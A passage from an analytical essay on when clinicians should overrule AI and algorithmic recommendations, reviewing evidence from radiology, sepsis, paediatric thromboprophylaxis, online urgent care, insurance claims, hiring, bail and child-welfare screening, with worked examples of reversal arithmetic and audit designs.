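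If her estimate and the AI's prediction come from independent evidence, the correct combined estimate is 63%. A radiologist who gives the prediction only 0.26 of its proper weight reaches 38%, which is much too low but still above the one-in-three threshold, so she correctly recommends follow-up. Of 100 such patients, 63 have a patch. Without the AI she would have missed all 63, which is as bad as 126 false alarms, whereas with it she causes only 37 false alarms. If she had started at 20% instead of 30%, she would have reached only 26% and still not recommended follow-up, so the AI would have neither helped nor harmed her decision.

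Now suppose that her estimate and the AI's are both based on the same faint shadow. When an X-ray looks like this to her and the patch is real, the AI usually gives a probability well above 50%. A prediction of 50% should therefore slightly lower her estimate, to, say, 23%. Instead, she treats it as new evidence of disease, raises her estimate to 38% and recommends follow-up. Of 100 such patients, 77 have no patch, so she causes 77 false alarms. Without the AI she would have missed 23 patches, which is as bad as 46 false alarms.

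The radiologists' answers fit this explanation. When the AI's prediction was between 20% and 60%, seeing it raised their estimates on average, but weighing the evidence correctly would have lowered them. Agarwal and colleagues also sorted the assessments by what would happen to a radiologist who ignored the shared evidence.

| Effect of ignoring the shared evidence | Share of assessments | Change in average error with the AI |
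|---|---|---|
| Estimate moves the right way, but not too far | 25.1% | 9.5 points lower |
| Estimate moves the right way, but may go too far | 52.4% | 3.2 points higher |
| Estimate moves the wrong way | 22.5% | 4.2 points higher |

The large gain in a quarter of the assessments almost exactly offsets the smaller losses in the rest. Some of this pattern may be noise, because the researchers sorted the assessments partly by the radiologists' unaided answers, and a radiologist who reads the same X-ray twice will not give exactly the same answer. This problem does not affect the finding that middling predictions do harm, because the AI's prediction for an X-ray never changes.

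Fear of lawsuits could also lead radiologists to raise their estimates after a worrying AI prediction but not lower them after a reassuring one. Agarwal and colleagues tested a simple version of this idea, in which radiologists report the higher of their own probability and the AI's, and found that it fit the radiologists' answers less well. When the AI's predicted probability of a finding was close to zero, radiologists lowered their estimates on average.

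The claim that radiologists ignored shared evidence is better supported than the claim that they gave the AI too little weight. The estimate of 0.26 is based on the probabilities they reported, without adjustment. When the researchers adjusted radiologists' unaided estimates to match how often the findings were present, the weights became almost equal, at 0.60 for the AI and 0.64 for the radiologist's own reading. The version in which radiologists ignored shared evidence still fit best.

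The AI's lead over the radiologists also depends on whose readings count as correct. When the standard is the other participants' average reading instead of the Mount Sinai panel's, the AI is more accurate than only 43% to 48% of the radiologists. However, this standard counts mistakes that most participants share as correct. The main result, that the AI's predictions did not make the radiologists' readings more accurate on average, holds under both standards.

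### Which X-rays a radiologist should read

Agarwal and colleagues used these results to design a delegation rule. The rule assigns each case to the AI, to a radiologist alone, or to a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction, depending on what that prediction is. They set the cost of a radiologist's time at $10 per patient, about what they had paid.

For cloudy patches, the AI should decide almost every case if a missed finding costs less than about $100. If it costs far more, radiologists should take part in 51% of cases, usually without seeing the AI's prediction. The rule that minimizes harm from errors also saves about $4.90 of radiologists' time per patient, compared with having an unaided radiologist read every X-ray.

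When the AI's predicted chance of a finding was close to zero, the AI alone was more accurate than radiologists who saw its prediction, because they adjusted their own estimates only part of the way towards it. When its prediction was uncertain, radiologists were more accurate than the AI, but seeing the prediction made them less accurate. If radiologists weighed the evidence correctly, then under the best rule they would see the prediction in most of the difficult cases. The AI would still decide 21% of cases alone if a missed finding cost $10,000, because the radiologist would only have agreed with it.

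This result supports delegation over the other two positions, but it counts against letting clinicians see every recommendation and reverse only those in which the model has low confidence. Seeing the model's output did harm in exactly those cases, so these radiologists would have done better if the hospital had hidden uncertain predictions from them. The calculation covers one finding at a time. Like CoDoC's figures, it also assumes that radiologists would read an X-ray the same way if they knew the AI had passed it to them. The experiment by Jabbour and colleagues gives reason to doubt that assumption.

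### Earlier experiments

The antidepressant experiment from the first section (Jacobs et al., 2021) had a similar result. Clinicians who saw the model's recommendations did worse than the model alone, so they must have rejected correct recommendations more often than they fixed wrong ones.

Gaube, Suresh and colleagues (2021), in *Do as AI say*, tested whether physicians recognise bad advice. They gave eight chest X-rays to 138 radiologists and to 127 physicians in internal or emergency medicine, who often look at chest X-rays but have less training in reading them. Each X-ray came with a short description of the patient and a suggested diagnosis. Every participant saw six correct suggestions and two wrong ones. Human experts had written all the suggestions, but half of the participants believed they came from an AI, and the others believed they came from an experienced radiologist.

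Labeling the suggestions as coming from an AI made no significant difference to diagnostic accuracy. Radiologists rated the suggestions lower in quality when they thought an AI had produced them, but were just as likely to follow them. Clinicians' stated opinions of an AI may therefore be a poor guide to how often they will overrule it.

Wrong suggestions had a large effect on diagnoses. About 28% of the radiologists gave the wrong diagnosis both times the suggestion was wrong, and 28% gave the right one both times. Among the other physicians, the figures were 42% and 17%. Gaube and colleagues call those who were wrong both times "susceptible". But each physician saw only two wrong suggestions, so these figures are weak evidence of lasting differences between people. If every radiologist had an even chance of rejecting each wrong suggestion, about a quarter would be wrong both times and a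 quarter right both times, close to the observed 28% for each.

Gaube and colleagues report that radiologists did about 40% better with correct suggestions than with wrong ones, and the other physicians about 38% better. The spread of individual scores suggests that these are differences in percentage points. If so, they can be used to estimate how well each group tells good advice from bad.

| | Radiologists | Other physicians |
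|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis after a wrong suggestion | 50% | 38% |
| Right diagnosis after a correct suggestion | 90% | 75% |
| Right diagnosis overall | 80% | 66% |
| Score from following every suggestion | 75% | 75% |
| Accuracy of advice above which departures do harm | 84% | 61% |

The radiologists were about five times as likely to replace a wrong suggestion with the right diagnosis as to replace a right suggestion with a wrong one, so they were more accurate than they would have been by following every suggestion. For the other physicians, the ratio was only about 1.5, and they were less accurate than the advice they received.

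The last row, calculated with the formula for the confidence cut-off in the previous section, suggests that the same radiologists would have lowered accuracy if the suggestions had been right 90% of the time instead of 75%. This assumes that they would have departed from good and bad advice at the same rates as in the experiment, but they might well have become less critical of more reliable advice. The experiment also had no unaided group, so the physicians may have made some of the wrong diagnoses even without bad advice. Still, the calculation shows that the same clinicians can improve on a mediocre model's answers and make a better model's answers worse, without becoming worse at spotting mistakes.

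### Trials with language models

Of the language model trials described earlier, the 2024 trial of GPT-4 by Goh and colleagues had the largest gap between assisted physicians and the model alone, at 16 points. *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, 2026) cites this trial as evidence that clinicians rely too little on accurate advice, although some of the doctors may never have asked the chatbot for that advice. The gaps were much smaller in the 2025 trial of treatment and management decisions and in the 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues.

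These scores do not show whether the doctors could recognise the model's mistakes. Doctors who copied nearly everything would score about as well as the model, but so would doctors who corrected many of its mistakes and changed slightly more of its correct answers to wrong ones. If the model became less accurate, the doctors who copied it would offer little protection compared with those who corrected it. A trial can distinguish the two groups by deliberately including wrong recommendations, as Gaube and colleagues did, and counting how often doctors reject them.

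The Kenyan trial offers more direct evidence, because physicians reviewed the tool's advice and the clinical officers' responses separately. The physicians approved of most of the red alerts and considered most of the officers' departures from them unjustified. The officers used the tool during real visits, so their judgement may differ from that of a specialist with time to study a written case.

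### Complex sepsis cases

In an experiment on sepsis, physicians did much better by departing from a model's recommendations than they would have by following them. Sivaraman and colleagues studied a system that recommends how much intravenous fluid to give patients with probable sepsis and whether to give them vasopressors (drugs that raise blood pressure). The system finds 100 similar past cases, groups them by treatment, and recommends the treatment followed by the fewest deaths.

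The researchers first compared the system's recommendations with what doctors had done for 6,928 patients. They combined deaths and changes in the severity of illness into a single score, and estimated that following the system would have produced better results overall. But in complicated cases, meaning patients with abnormal results in many organ systems and those for whom the system rated very different treatments as plausible, its estimated score was slightly worse than the doctors', although the difference could be due to chance.

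They then gave 228 American critical care physicians written versions of six complicated cases, and each physician decided on four to six of them. Each case offered 14 to 16 treatments. Five sepsis experts, who had not seen the system's output, had already rated every treatment, and a decision counted as optimal if it had the highest rating for that case. One group of physicians saw a single recommended treatment, another saw two or three to consider, and a third saw one to three to avoid. Every physician also decided one case without help.

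| | Optimal decisions |
|---|---|
| Physicians without help | 47.1% |
| Physicians shown one recommended treatment | 56.3% |
| Always following the recommended treatment (simulated) | 31.8% |
| Physicians shown options to consider | 47.9% |
| Physicians shown options to avoid | 42.9% |

Physicians shown a recommended treatment chose something else in about 73% of their decisions. By the reversal formula, those departures raised the share of optimal decisions by 24.5 percentage points, a net gain of about one optimal decision for every three departures. Requiring physicians to follow the system would have been harmful in these cases.

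The physicians succeeded partly by adjusting bad recommendations rather than refusing them outright. Without seeing the system's recommendation, physicians chose the same treatment 8% of the time, and seeing it raised this by about 19 percentage points. The increase was not significantly smaller when the recommendation was poor. But physicians also often chose a treatment close to the recommended one, for example by accepting the amount of fluid and changing the vasopressor. They did this in 39% of decisions when the recommendation was poor and 21% when it was good. When the recommendation was poor, these close choices were optimal far more often than choices further away.

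Sivaraman and colleagues call this "advice adaptation" and think that an unexpected recommendation made physicians reconsider the case. Only seven of the 158 participants who left comments wrote that the advice had made them think harder or look at the patient again, so this explanation is tentative. Five of the seven had seen a single recommended treatment. Adaptation is also harder to fit into a policy that treats every recommendation as either followed or reversed. In the Kenyan trial, the most common response to a red alert was to follow part of the advice as well.

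This experiment is good evidence for letting physicians overrule the system in cases like these, but it does not refute the argument for following a model that outperforms physicians, because unaided physicians made the optimal decision more often than this system did. The researchers had deliberately chosen the kind of cases in which it performed poorly. The written cases also gave physicians details from examinations and scans that the system did not use. Physicians who received a recommended treatment did better than those without help, but the difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.077).

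Delegation fits the results better than either simpler policy. The system seemed more useful than doctors' usual decisions across all patients but less useful in complicated cases, and the researchers could identify many of those cases in advance by counting abnormal results. A hospital could follow the system for straightforward patients and let physicians decide on the rest. The experiment did not include straightforward cases, so it cannot show whether physicians would have made good recommendations worse in those cases.

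### Automation bias

Supporters of following the model worry that clinicians will overrule it when it is right. Automation bias is the opposite mistake, following the model when it is wrong. In the experiment by Jabbour and colleagues, wrong predictions led clinicians to choose worse treatments than they chose without AI. Some of the sepsis physicians were shown a list of treatments to avoid, which sometimes included good treatments. When it did, only 4.1% of them chose a listed treatment, compared with 15.5% of physicians without help.

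Gaube and colleagues suggest that physicians who see advice first look for features on the X-ray that confirm it. This is most dangerous for abnormalities that are easy to overlook. The gap in diagnostic accuracy between good and bad advice was especially large for two X-rays with abnormalities behind the heart or at the top of the lungs, where readers often miss them. If the model's advice is "normal", the physician has no reason from it to check those places.

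If a policy required clinicians to follow every recommendation, all of the model's mistakes would reach the patient. A hospital might instead ask clinicians to reverse the model less often. If they then made half as many reversals of each kind, the net effect of their reversals would also halve, whether it was good or bad. In the earlier example where clinicians fixed 40 errors and spoiled 20 right answers, they would now fix 20 and spoil 10, so the net gain would fall from 20 patients to 10. If they had been fixing 20 and spoiling 40, the net loss would fall from 20 patients to 10.

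Clinicians might instead give up the reversals they are least sure of. Participants in the study by Gaube and colleagues were less confident in their wrong diagnoses than in their correct ones. If the same is true of reversals, a policy that discouraged clinicians from overruling the model only when they were unsure would prevent more bad reversals than good ones. But clinicians who are unsure about the model's answer may stop looking for mistakes once the hospital has told them to follow it.

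### Choosing the clinicians

A hospital that wanted to let only some clinicians overrule the model would find it hard to identify the ones who do it well. In the radiology experiment, 48% of the radiologists did better on average with the AI, and the rest did no better or did worse. Yu, Moehring and colleagues studied 140 of these radiologists in *Heterogeneity and predictors of the effects of AI assistance on radiologists* (2024) and found that years of experience, subspecialty and familiarity with AI tools did not reliably predict how much a radiologist would benefit. This evidence therefore gives little support for letting only senior staff overrule the model.

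Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked at how well all 227 radiologists judged their own accuracy. A radiologist whose average confidence is 90% is well calibrated if they are right 90% of the time and overconfident if they are right 80% of the time. Among radiologists with similar accuracy, the better calibrated gained more from the AI. The average gain in accuracy was 0.52 percentage points, and calibration that was one standard deviation better was associated with an extra gain of 0.49 points.

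This result makes sense, because clinicians who know when their own readings are unreliable should be better at deciding when to follow the model. However, it is an association, and it was not statistically significant when Martin used only readings with clinical history or when Martin used a different measure of calibration. The accuracy measure is also crude, because it counts yes/no answers across 15 findings, most of which were rare. Radiologists scored about 90% without the AI, and answering "no" to everything would have scored higher.

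### Training and feedback

The radiologists in the experiment had received more than a sentence or two of instruction, yet most still used the AI badly enough to lose its benefit. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether longer training or more experience would help. Based on their model, the content of the training may matter, because telling radiologists to trust the AI more could make their decisions worse.

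The radiologist in the earlier example puts the chance of a cloudy patch at 20% before the AI predicts 50%. If she gives the prediction 0.26 of its proper weight, she reaches 26% and leaves her answer unchanged. If training persuades her to give it full weight, she reaches 50% and recommends follow-up. This is correct if the AI's evidence is independent of hers. But if both estimates are based on the same shadow, she has made a mistake that her distrust of the AI would have prevented.

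*Learning from an Unknown DGP* (2026), an experiment on how people revise their beliefs after AI advice, suggests that such training could easily have this effect. Its estimates indicate that people give the advice more weight when they believe the AI is accurate and less when they are confident in their own view. Publishing a model's overall accuracy could therefore change how much clinicians trust it without teaching them which of its answers to doubt.

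Gaube and colleagues propose training clinicians on a library of cases that show a system's strengths and weaknesses. The library could include X-rays that are difficult for both the clinician and the model, and reveal the right answer after each one. A radiologist could then learn that a prediction of 50% means little when the image already looks suspicious, or that the model often mistakes old surgical changes for blood. The proposal is sensible, but they did not test it. The re-analysis of 74 earlier studies also supports giving clinicians feedback, since it attributed those studies' poor results to too little attention to learning.

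General courses on AI may not be enough to help clinicians recognise wrong recommendations, because a doctor can know that language models make mistakes without being able to tell whether a particular answer is wrong. Sivaraman and colleagues' evidence that clinicians often use AI poorly includes a 2026 randomised trial of automation bias in physicians who had trained in AI literacy.

Feedback also requires finding out what was wrong with the patient. A radiologist can learn within days whether a biopsy found cancer, but gets no such result for patients who never had a biopsy. Clinicians who learn only from cases with follow-up may become overconfident about the rest.

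### Displaying confidence and explanations

Gaube and colleagues recommend that software display its confidence in a form that physicians can understand. A number alone may not work. In the radiology experiment, the AI displayed a probability for every finding, and radiologists still did worse when those probabilities were in the middle of the range. Software could instead show the radiologist how often a finding was present in past cases where the radiologist and the AI gave similar estimates. That would account for the evidence they share, but the radiologist would have to give an estimate first, and the hospital would need enough past cases with known answers.

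*Bidirectional human-AI collaboration in brain tumour assessments* (2025) reports a more hopeful result from 11 radiologists who worked with and without a model's support. The researchers measured how much more accurate each radiologist was when highly confident, and how closely confidence tracked accuracy. Two of the 11 did well on both measures without support, and eight did with it. One likely reason is that agreement with the model was a good cue for when to be confident. The group is very small, and better calibration helps patients only if radiologists use it to decide which answers to change.

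Explanations might help clinicians find the flaw in a wrong answer, but they can also make the answer more convincing. In the trial by Everett and colleagues, the model compared its reasoning with the doctor's, but the doctors did not score higher than the model alone. In the sepsis experiment, a single recommendation worked better than the list of options to avoid, although the researchers had expected the less direct list to encourage independent thinking. Some physicians complained that the system showed conflicting options with similar confidence. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest showing the simplest recommendation first, letting physicians open further details, and marking complicated cases where the system is less reliable.

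Marwaha and colleagues argue that an algorithm must be accurate and also change physicians' minds when they are wrong. They suggest structured procedures for handling disagreements between physician and algorithm. Such a procedure might require the physician to name and check the finding that supports each answer. Persuasion alone would be a poor goal, because more persuasive software will also be more persuasive when it is wrong. A hospital can test a new display or procedure by including some wrong recommendations in a set of practice cases. If acceptance of right and wrong recommendations rises equally, the change has increased physicians' trust without improving their judgement.

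## What reversals have done in routine practice

Researchers who run an experiment know the right answer to every case, so they can count the good and bad reversals. In *Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy*, clinicians rejected the model's advice 104 times and reached the right diagnosis in 33 of those cases. Hospitals can seldom make such a count, because nobody sees what would have happened if the clinician had followed the recommendation. Studies of routine practice must work around this problem to show whether clinicians' reversals reflect information that the model lacks.

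### The biopsy nobody performed

Suppose a model recommends a biopsy for 200 patients. A doctor performs 120 of them, finding 36 cancers, and decides against the other 80. If she is good at spotting the model's false alarms, only four of those 80 patients might have cancer. If she does no better than chance, about 24 would.

Suppose also that missing a cancer is ten times as bad as an unnecessary biopsy. If she missed four cancers, her reversals did more good than harm, because she spared 76 patients a needless biopsy and the misses count as 40 needless biopsies. If she missed 24, her reversals did more harm than good, because she spared 56 patients and the misses count as 240. Her records list 120 biopsies and 36 cancers in both cases. Some of the missed cancers will be diagnosed eventually, but perhaps years later and at another hospital.

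If a clinician performs a biopsy against the model's advice, she gets a result. She learns of every false alarm she acted on and every cancer she found that the model had missed, but not of the cancers that the model found and she dismissed.

De Véricourt and Gurkan studied this problem mathematically in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* (2023). In their model, a decision maker supervises a machine over many similar tasks, such as deciding on biopsies, and revises their opinion of it as results come in. The decision maker learns whether the machine was right only when they act, which de Véricourt and Gurkan call "verification bias".

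A simplified example shows how a doctor can stop learning about a model. She thinks a new model is equally likely to be good or poor. Biopsies recommended by a good model find cancer 40% of the time, and those recommended by a poor model 20% of the time. She follows the model's advice three times and finds no cancer, so she should now put the chance that the model is good at about 30%. If she follows the model only while she thinks that chance is at least a third, she stops and gets no further results that could change her mind. A good model would produce three negative biopsies in a row about 22% of the time.

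In some situations, the decision maker in *Is Your Machine Better Than You?* never reaches a firm opinion of the machine and keeps overruling it regularly without ever ignoring it completely. In others, they may come to believe that the machine is better when it isn't. Both outcomes can occur without algorithm aversion. In *Machines can make better decisions than humans* (2023), a press release from ESMT Berlin, the business school where both researchers work, Gurkan recommends "complete learning with the machines constantly, not just selectively".

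The argument is theoretical and does not show how often clinicians get stuck this way. Doctors also learn about a model from colleagues and published studies, and follow-up scans reveal some of the cancers they missed. A hospital would not solve the problem by following every recommendation, because if the model advises against a biopsy and everyone complies, a missed cancer stays just as hidden.

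Clinicians' agreement with a model is much easier to measure than accuracy, but it is a poor substitute. *AI-Assisted Clinical Decision Support Versus Standard Teleconsultation in Adult Medicine* reports that clinicians in 102,059 online primary care visits chose the software's top diagnosis 60.9% of the time and some diagnosis from its list 84.2% of the time. The clinicians had access to the list, so some of this agreement may be deference to the software.

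### Online urgent care

When outcomes are missing, researchers can ask other doctors to judge the decisions. Zeltzer, Kugler and colleagues (2025), in *Comparison of Initial Artificial Intelligence (AI) and Final Physician Recommendations*, did this for 461 visits to an online urgent care clinic. Cedars-Sinai, a Los Angeles hospital, runs the clinic with K Health, which made the clinic's software.

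Patients answered about 25 questions in a chat. The software combined their answers with their medical records and suggested diagnoses, prescriptions, tests and referrals. A physician then saw the patient by video and made the final decisions. The software combines models trained on records of past visits with rules taken from medical guidelines, and is not a large language model. When it cannot determine with confidence whether a patient needs an emergency department, it gives no other advice, and Zeltzer and colleagues excluded those visits.

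The physician and the software agreed on everything in 262 of the 461 visits and differed on at least one point in the other 199. Experienced physicians reviewed all 199 disagreements and 85 randomly chosen visits with full agreement. At least two reviewers rated each set of recommendations, and Zeltzer and colleagues weighted the ratings to represent all 461 visits.

| Rating | Software's initial advice | Physician's final decision |
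|---|---|---|
| Optimal | 77.1% | 67.1% |
| Reasonable | 9.1% | 12.1% |
| Inadequate | 11.1% | 16.1% |
| Potentially harmful | 2.8% | 4.6% |

The software's advice received the better rating in 20.8% of visits and the physician's decision in 11.3%. If every physician had read the advice first, then by the reversal formula their changes would have lowered the share of optimal decisions by ten percentage points, even though the physicians had spoken to the patients and the software had only the chat and the records.

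But the physicians had to scroll down to see the advice, and nobody knows how often they did. If most of them never looked, the study mainly compares unaided physicians with the software and provides little evidence about what happens when a physician knowingly overrules it.

The ratings may also favour the software. K Health paid for the study, eight of the eleven authors worked for the company, and its employees helped review the cases. Zeltzer, who works at Tel Aviv University, and the two authors from Cedars-Sinai led the interpretation and say they did so independently. The reviewers could tell which recommendations came from the software because the formats differed. A decision had to follow guidelines to receive the top rating, and the software has guidelines built in. More than half of the disagreements needed a third reviewer because the first two gave very different scores. Nobody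 followed up the patients to see who recovered.

The software's advantage also varied with the complaint. Urinary symptoms accounted for about a fifth of the visits but roughly two-thirds of the software's net lead. In those visits, its advice was rated better 40.8% of the time and the physician's decision 9.2%. One common fault was treating recurrent urinary infections without ordering a urine test. The figures were much closer for respiratory symptoms, at 15.9% and 11.7%, and equal for vaginal symptoms. A hospital that accepted these ratings might limit when physicians can overrule the software on urine tests but let them overrule it freely on coughs.

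In 111 of the disagreements, the physician and the model received different ratings and at least one rating was inadequate or worse. The physician did better in 40 of these cases. In about three in ten of those 40, the reviewers explained that the patient's story had changed since the chat or that the physician could see something on the video, such as a burst blood vessel in the eye. Supporters of reversals have this kind of contextual information in mind. More often, the physician showed better judgement, for instance by not sending a young, healthy patient with COVID-19 to an emergency department.

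### Blood clots in children

*Model-Guided Decision-Making for Thromboprophylaxis and Hospital-Acquired Thromboembolic Events Among Hospitalized Children* (Walker, French and colleagues, 2023) reports a trial that tracked patient outcomes at Vanderbilt University's children's hospital in Nashville. The trial tested a model that estimates each patient's risk of developing a blood clot in hospital and updates the estimate daily. Software randomly assigned 17,427 hospital stays to usual care or to the intervention, in which a blood specialist reviewed patients whose predicted risk reached 2.5% and, if it seemed safe, advised the treating team to start a blood thinner.

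The specialist recommended treatment in 287 stays, and the teams started it in 74 (25.8%). Clots developed in 77 stays in the intervention group (0.9%) and 58 in the usual-care group (0.7%). The difference could be due to chance, because the confidence interval runs from 0.4 fewer clots per 1,000 stays in the intervention group to 4.8 more.

The model predicted clots well. In the usual-care group, it predicted a risk of at least 2.5% for 86% of the patients who developed clots and a lower risk for 90% of those who did not. Walker and colleagues therefore attribute the disappointing result mainly to the teams' refusals.

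Their own figures make that explanation doubtful. Only nine clots occurred in the 213 stays where a team refused the advice. Even if treatment had prevented all nine, the intervention group would still have had 68 clots, ten more than the usual-care group, so the low rate of acceptance cannot explain why the intervention failed to reduce clots. Another seven clots occurred in patients who received the recommended treatment. Most of the rest, 55 clots, developed in patients with a high estimated risk for whom the specialist never recommended a blood thinner. The researchers did not review patients at weekends or on holidays, and they ruled out many others because of prematurity, planned surgery or a risk of bleeding.

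It is harder to say whether the refusals were wise. Clots developed in 4.2% of the stays where teams refused and 9.5% of those where they accepted. The teams may have known which children were in little danger. They often said that a patient was about to go home or would soon lose a central line (a tube in a large vein, which can cause clots), and such plans may not appear in the record the model uses that day. But the numbers are small, and after adjustment for estimated risk, the difference between each group and comparable patients in usual care could be due to chance. A child who goes home the next day also has less time to develop a clot in hospital, whether or not refusing treatment was wise.

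Some teams said they feared bleeding. Of the 74 treated patients, three had minor bleeding and none bled seriously. This is reassuring, but 74 patients are too few to rule out a rare serious bleed. Walker and colleagues also suggest that the doses may have been too low. If the treatment did not work, refusing it did not harm the patients.

The trial is also an imperfect test of reversals, because the treating teams never saw the model's estimate. They heard a recommendation from a colleague who had already judged the patient suitable. They might have accepted a computer's advice even less often, or taken the advice more seriously if they had seen the estimate.

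### Insurance claims in Chile

In Chile, doctors who work for an insurer decide whether a patient's injury is work-related. If it is, the insurer pays for treatment and all lost wages. Alé-Chilet, Atal and colleagues (2022), in *The Impact of Recommendation Systems on Experts*, studied an alert the insurer introduced in November 2019 in 25 of its 82 clinics, chosen at random. When a doctor entered a diagnosis the insurer had rarely covered, the alert said the diagnosis had a high probability of being ineligible.

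Doctors accepted 35% of such claims on average, and the alert reduced that share by 3.9 percentage points. A panel in each clinic, made up of the head physician, an administrator and an assistant, reviewed the doctors' decisions the next day and could change them. Its members knew about the trial but not which cases had triggered an alert. Before the alert was introduced, the panels changed about 3% of decisions. Alé-Chilet and colleagues estimate that the alert cut this rate by 1.9 points, or nearly two-thirds, relative to other diagnoses in the same clinics. But corrections of those other diagnoses rose by 0.9 points, which may be chance. If the rise was not chance, the net improvement was about one point, or a third of the corrections.

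The doctors made better decisions with the alert by the panel's standard, but that standard is one-sided. The panel belonged to the insurer, and its reversals almost always changed acceptances into refusals. It reversed a doctor's refusal in only 0.3% of visits. An alert that leads doctors to refuse more claims will leave such a panel less to correct, whether or not the extra refusals are fair. If a doctor wrongly turns a worker away, the mistake will probably go unnoticed, as with the patient who never had a biopsy.

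The doctors still accepted about a third of the claims in the study, and the panel left most of those decisions unchanged, so many decisions to accept a claim despite an alert must have stood. This is weak evidence that those decisions were right, because the panel reviewed cases from a list until it ran out of time.

Doctors could plausibly know better than this alert at times, because it used only the diagnosis and the insurer's past decisions, whereas eligibility depends on how the accident happened, which the patient can explain. The alert had a larger effect on doctors who had been with the insurer longer and on those who had previously accepted more claims. If doctors had treated it as information, it would probably have influenced newcomers most, because they had seen the fewest claims. Alé-Chilet and colleagues conclude that the alert partly changed what doctors wanted to do, perhaps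 by making them more reluctant to go against the insurer.

The same could easily happen in a hospital, where clinicians who think management will notice their reversals may make fewer of them without getting better at choosing which to make. The rest of the study applies less well to hospitals, because the doctors were judging who should pay rather than diagnosing patients. The insurer also had a financial interest in those judgments, and one of the study's authors worked for it until 2021.

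### Hiring

Employers have the same problem as the doctor who decides against a biopsy, because they never see how the people they rejected would have done the job. In *Discretion in Hiring* (2018), the economists Mitchell Hoffman, Lisa Kahn and Danielle Li studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. The test rated each applicant green, yellow or red, but managers could hire whomever they liked.

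Hoffman, Kahn and Li counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone while a better-rated applicant was available. Among managers with similar applicants, those who made more exceptions hired people who left sooner. Firms later hired some of the applicants whom managers had passed over, and these people tended to stay longer than the lower-rated applicants chosen ahead of them. If the managers had been using valuable private information, the applicants they preferred should have stayed longer.

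A hospital could use the same two comparisons. It could check whether doctors who reverse a model more often than their colleagues have worse results with similar patients, and it could follow patients who eventually received the treatment that a doctor had first refused. Both comparisons are more likely to mislead in medicine, because sicker patients often go to particular doctors, and a patient who has a biopsy six months late may have it because new symptoms appeared.

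The managers' poor record is weaker evidence about clinicians. An interview is notoriously weak evidence of how long someone will stay in a job, while an examination or a patient's history can settle a diagnosis. Managers may also have wanted something besides long service, such as speed or a pleasant manner, so some of their exceptions might have been sensible. Doctors have other aims too. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet cite a study which found that doctors reorder their tasks to group similar ones, which saves mental effort but may make them less productive in the long run.

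### Bail

A judge who decides whether to release a defendant before trial learns whether the defendant misbehaves only if the defendant is released. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang address this problem in *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023). Courts assign cases to judges more or less at random, and some judges release nearly everyone, so those judges' cases show how defendants whom other judges would have detained are likely to behave.

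The same method can estimate how many cancers the skipped biopsies would have found. Suppose the doctor who performed only 120 of the 200 recommended biopsies has a colleague who performs nearly all of them, and a rota assigns patients to the two at random. If the colleague finds about 60 cancers in 200 patients, the first doctor's patients probably had about 60 as well. She found 36, so her 80 reversals missed about 24 and were no better than skipping biopsies at random. If the colleague finds only 40, the first doctor missed about four.

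Angelova, Dobbie and Yang found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overruled it, and that most of these judges made reversals that were no better than random. The other 10% did better than the algorithm. They seemed to make more use of relevant facts that the algorithm lacked, and to react less to dramatic but uninformative events.

This is direct evidence that reversals can contain information a model lacks, but also that most people's may not. An average over all clinicians could hide a similar minority whose reversals do. We shouldn't expect the same 90% in a hospital, because a bail hearing may last only a few minutes, while a clinician can order another test and see the patient again the next day. The method also works only if some doctors almost always follow the model and patients reach doctors at random, which is plausible in an emergency department but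 not where patients choose their specialist.

### Child welfare

People can do better when the software has plainly malfunctioned. In Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, staff who answer a child-abuse hotline decide which reports to investigate. They see a risk score from 1 to 20 that a model calculates from county records. For a time, a technical fault made the system display some wrong scores. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova compared the scores staff saw with those the model should have produced.

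The staff were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed a supervisor's approval to override it. They did not know about the fault, so they must have noticed that some scores did not fit what they knew about the families.

This supports the argument that clinicians need a way to stop a model that has gone wrong, for example because it has read another patient's record. A hospital could run the same test whenever it discovers that a laboratory feed or scanner has been sending bad data, by recalculating the recommendations and checking whether clinicians reversed the corrupted ones more often.

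But a miscalculated score is easier to catch than the ordinary errors of a model that works as intended. In this study, a "wrong" score is one that differed from the score the model should have given, whether or not it predicted what happened to the child. The staff may have been good at noticing absurd scores and still have made worse decisions by overruling correctly calculated ones. They also had experience screening reports without the tool, and staff who had never done so might find an odd score harder to recognise.

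### Auditing reversals

A hospital can study reversals without waiting for a natural experiment by recording every recommendation, what the clinician did, and the reason for each reversal. Reviewers can then judge a random sample of the reversals.

The urgent care study is a useful template, though it has some obvious flaws to fix. Zeltzer and colleagues reviewed every disagreement but only about a third of the agreements, and counted each reviewed agreement roughly three times to make up for the rest. A hospital should also review some cases in which clinicians followed the model, because these show which of its errors they failed to catch. To keep the review blind, someone should rewrite both recommendations in the same format, without saying which came from the model. The reviewers should not work for the company that sells the model. They should see everything the clinician knew at the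 time, but not what happened to the patient afterwards, since a bad outcome can make a reasonable decision look careless.

Suppose reviewers examine 100 reversals of yes/no recommendations and find the following.

| Clinician's reason | Reversals reviewed | Clinician right | Model right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A fact the model did not have | 30 | 22 | 8 |
| A different reading of the same scan | 50 | 17 | 33 |
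| No reason recorded | 20 | 8 | 12 |
| **Total** | **100** | **47** | **53** |

Overall, these reversals lost six right answers. Those based on a fact the model lacked gained 14, while those based on a different reading of the same scan lost 16. The hospital would do better to allow the first kind and require a second reader for the other than to forbid all reversals. As with confidence cut-offs, it should count reversals of the model's "yes" and "no" answers separately. Grand-Clément and Pauphilet describe research on sales forecasts in which the value of people's adjustments depended on their size and direction.

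Comparing individual clinicians takes many more reviews. If 20 clinicians made those 100 reversals, the reviewers saw about five from each. A clinician whose reversals are right only half the time has a 19% chance of being right in at least four out of five. If all 20 were right only half the time, three or four would still look excellent by luck. The hospital would need to pool several years of cases before letting only some clinicians reverse the model. Even the result for the most successful reason for reversing is uncertain, since 22 correct reversals out of 30 is compatible with a true rate of about 54% to 88%.

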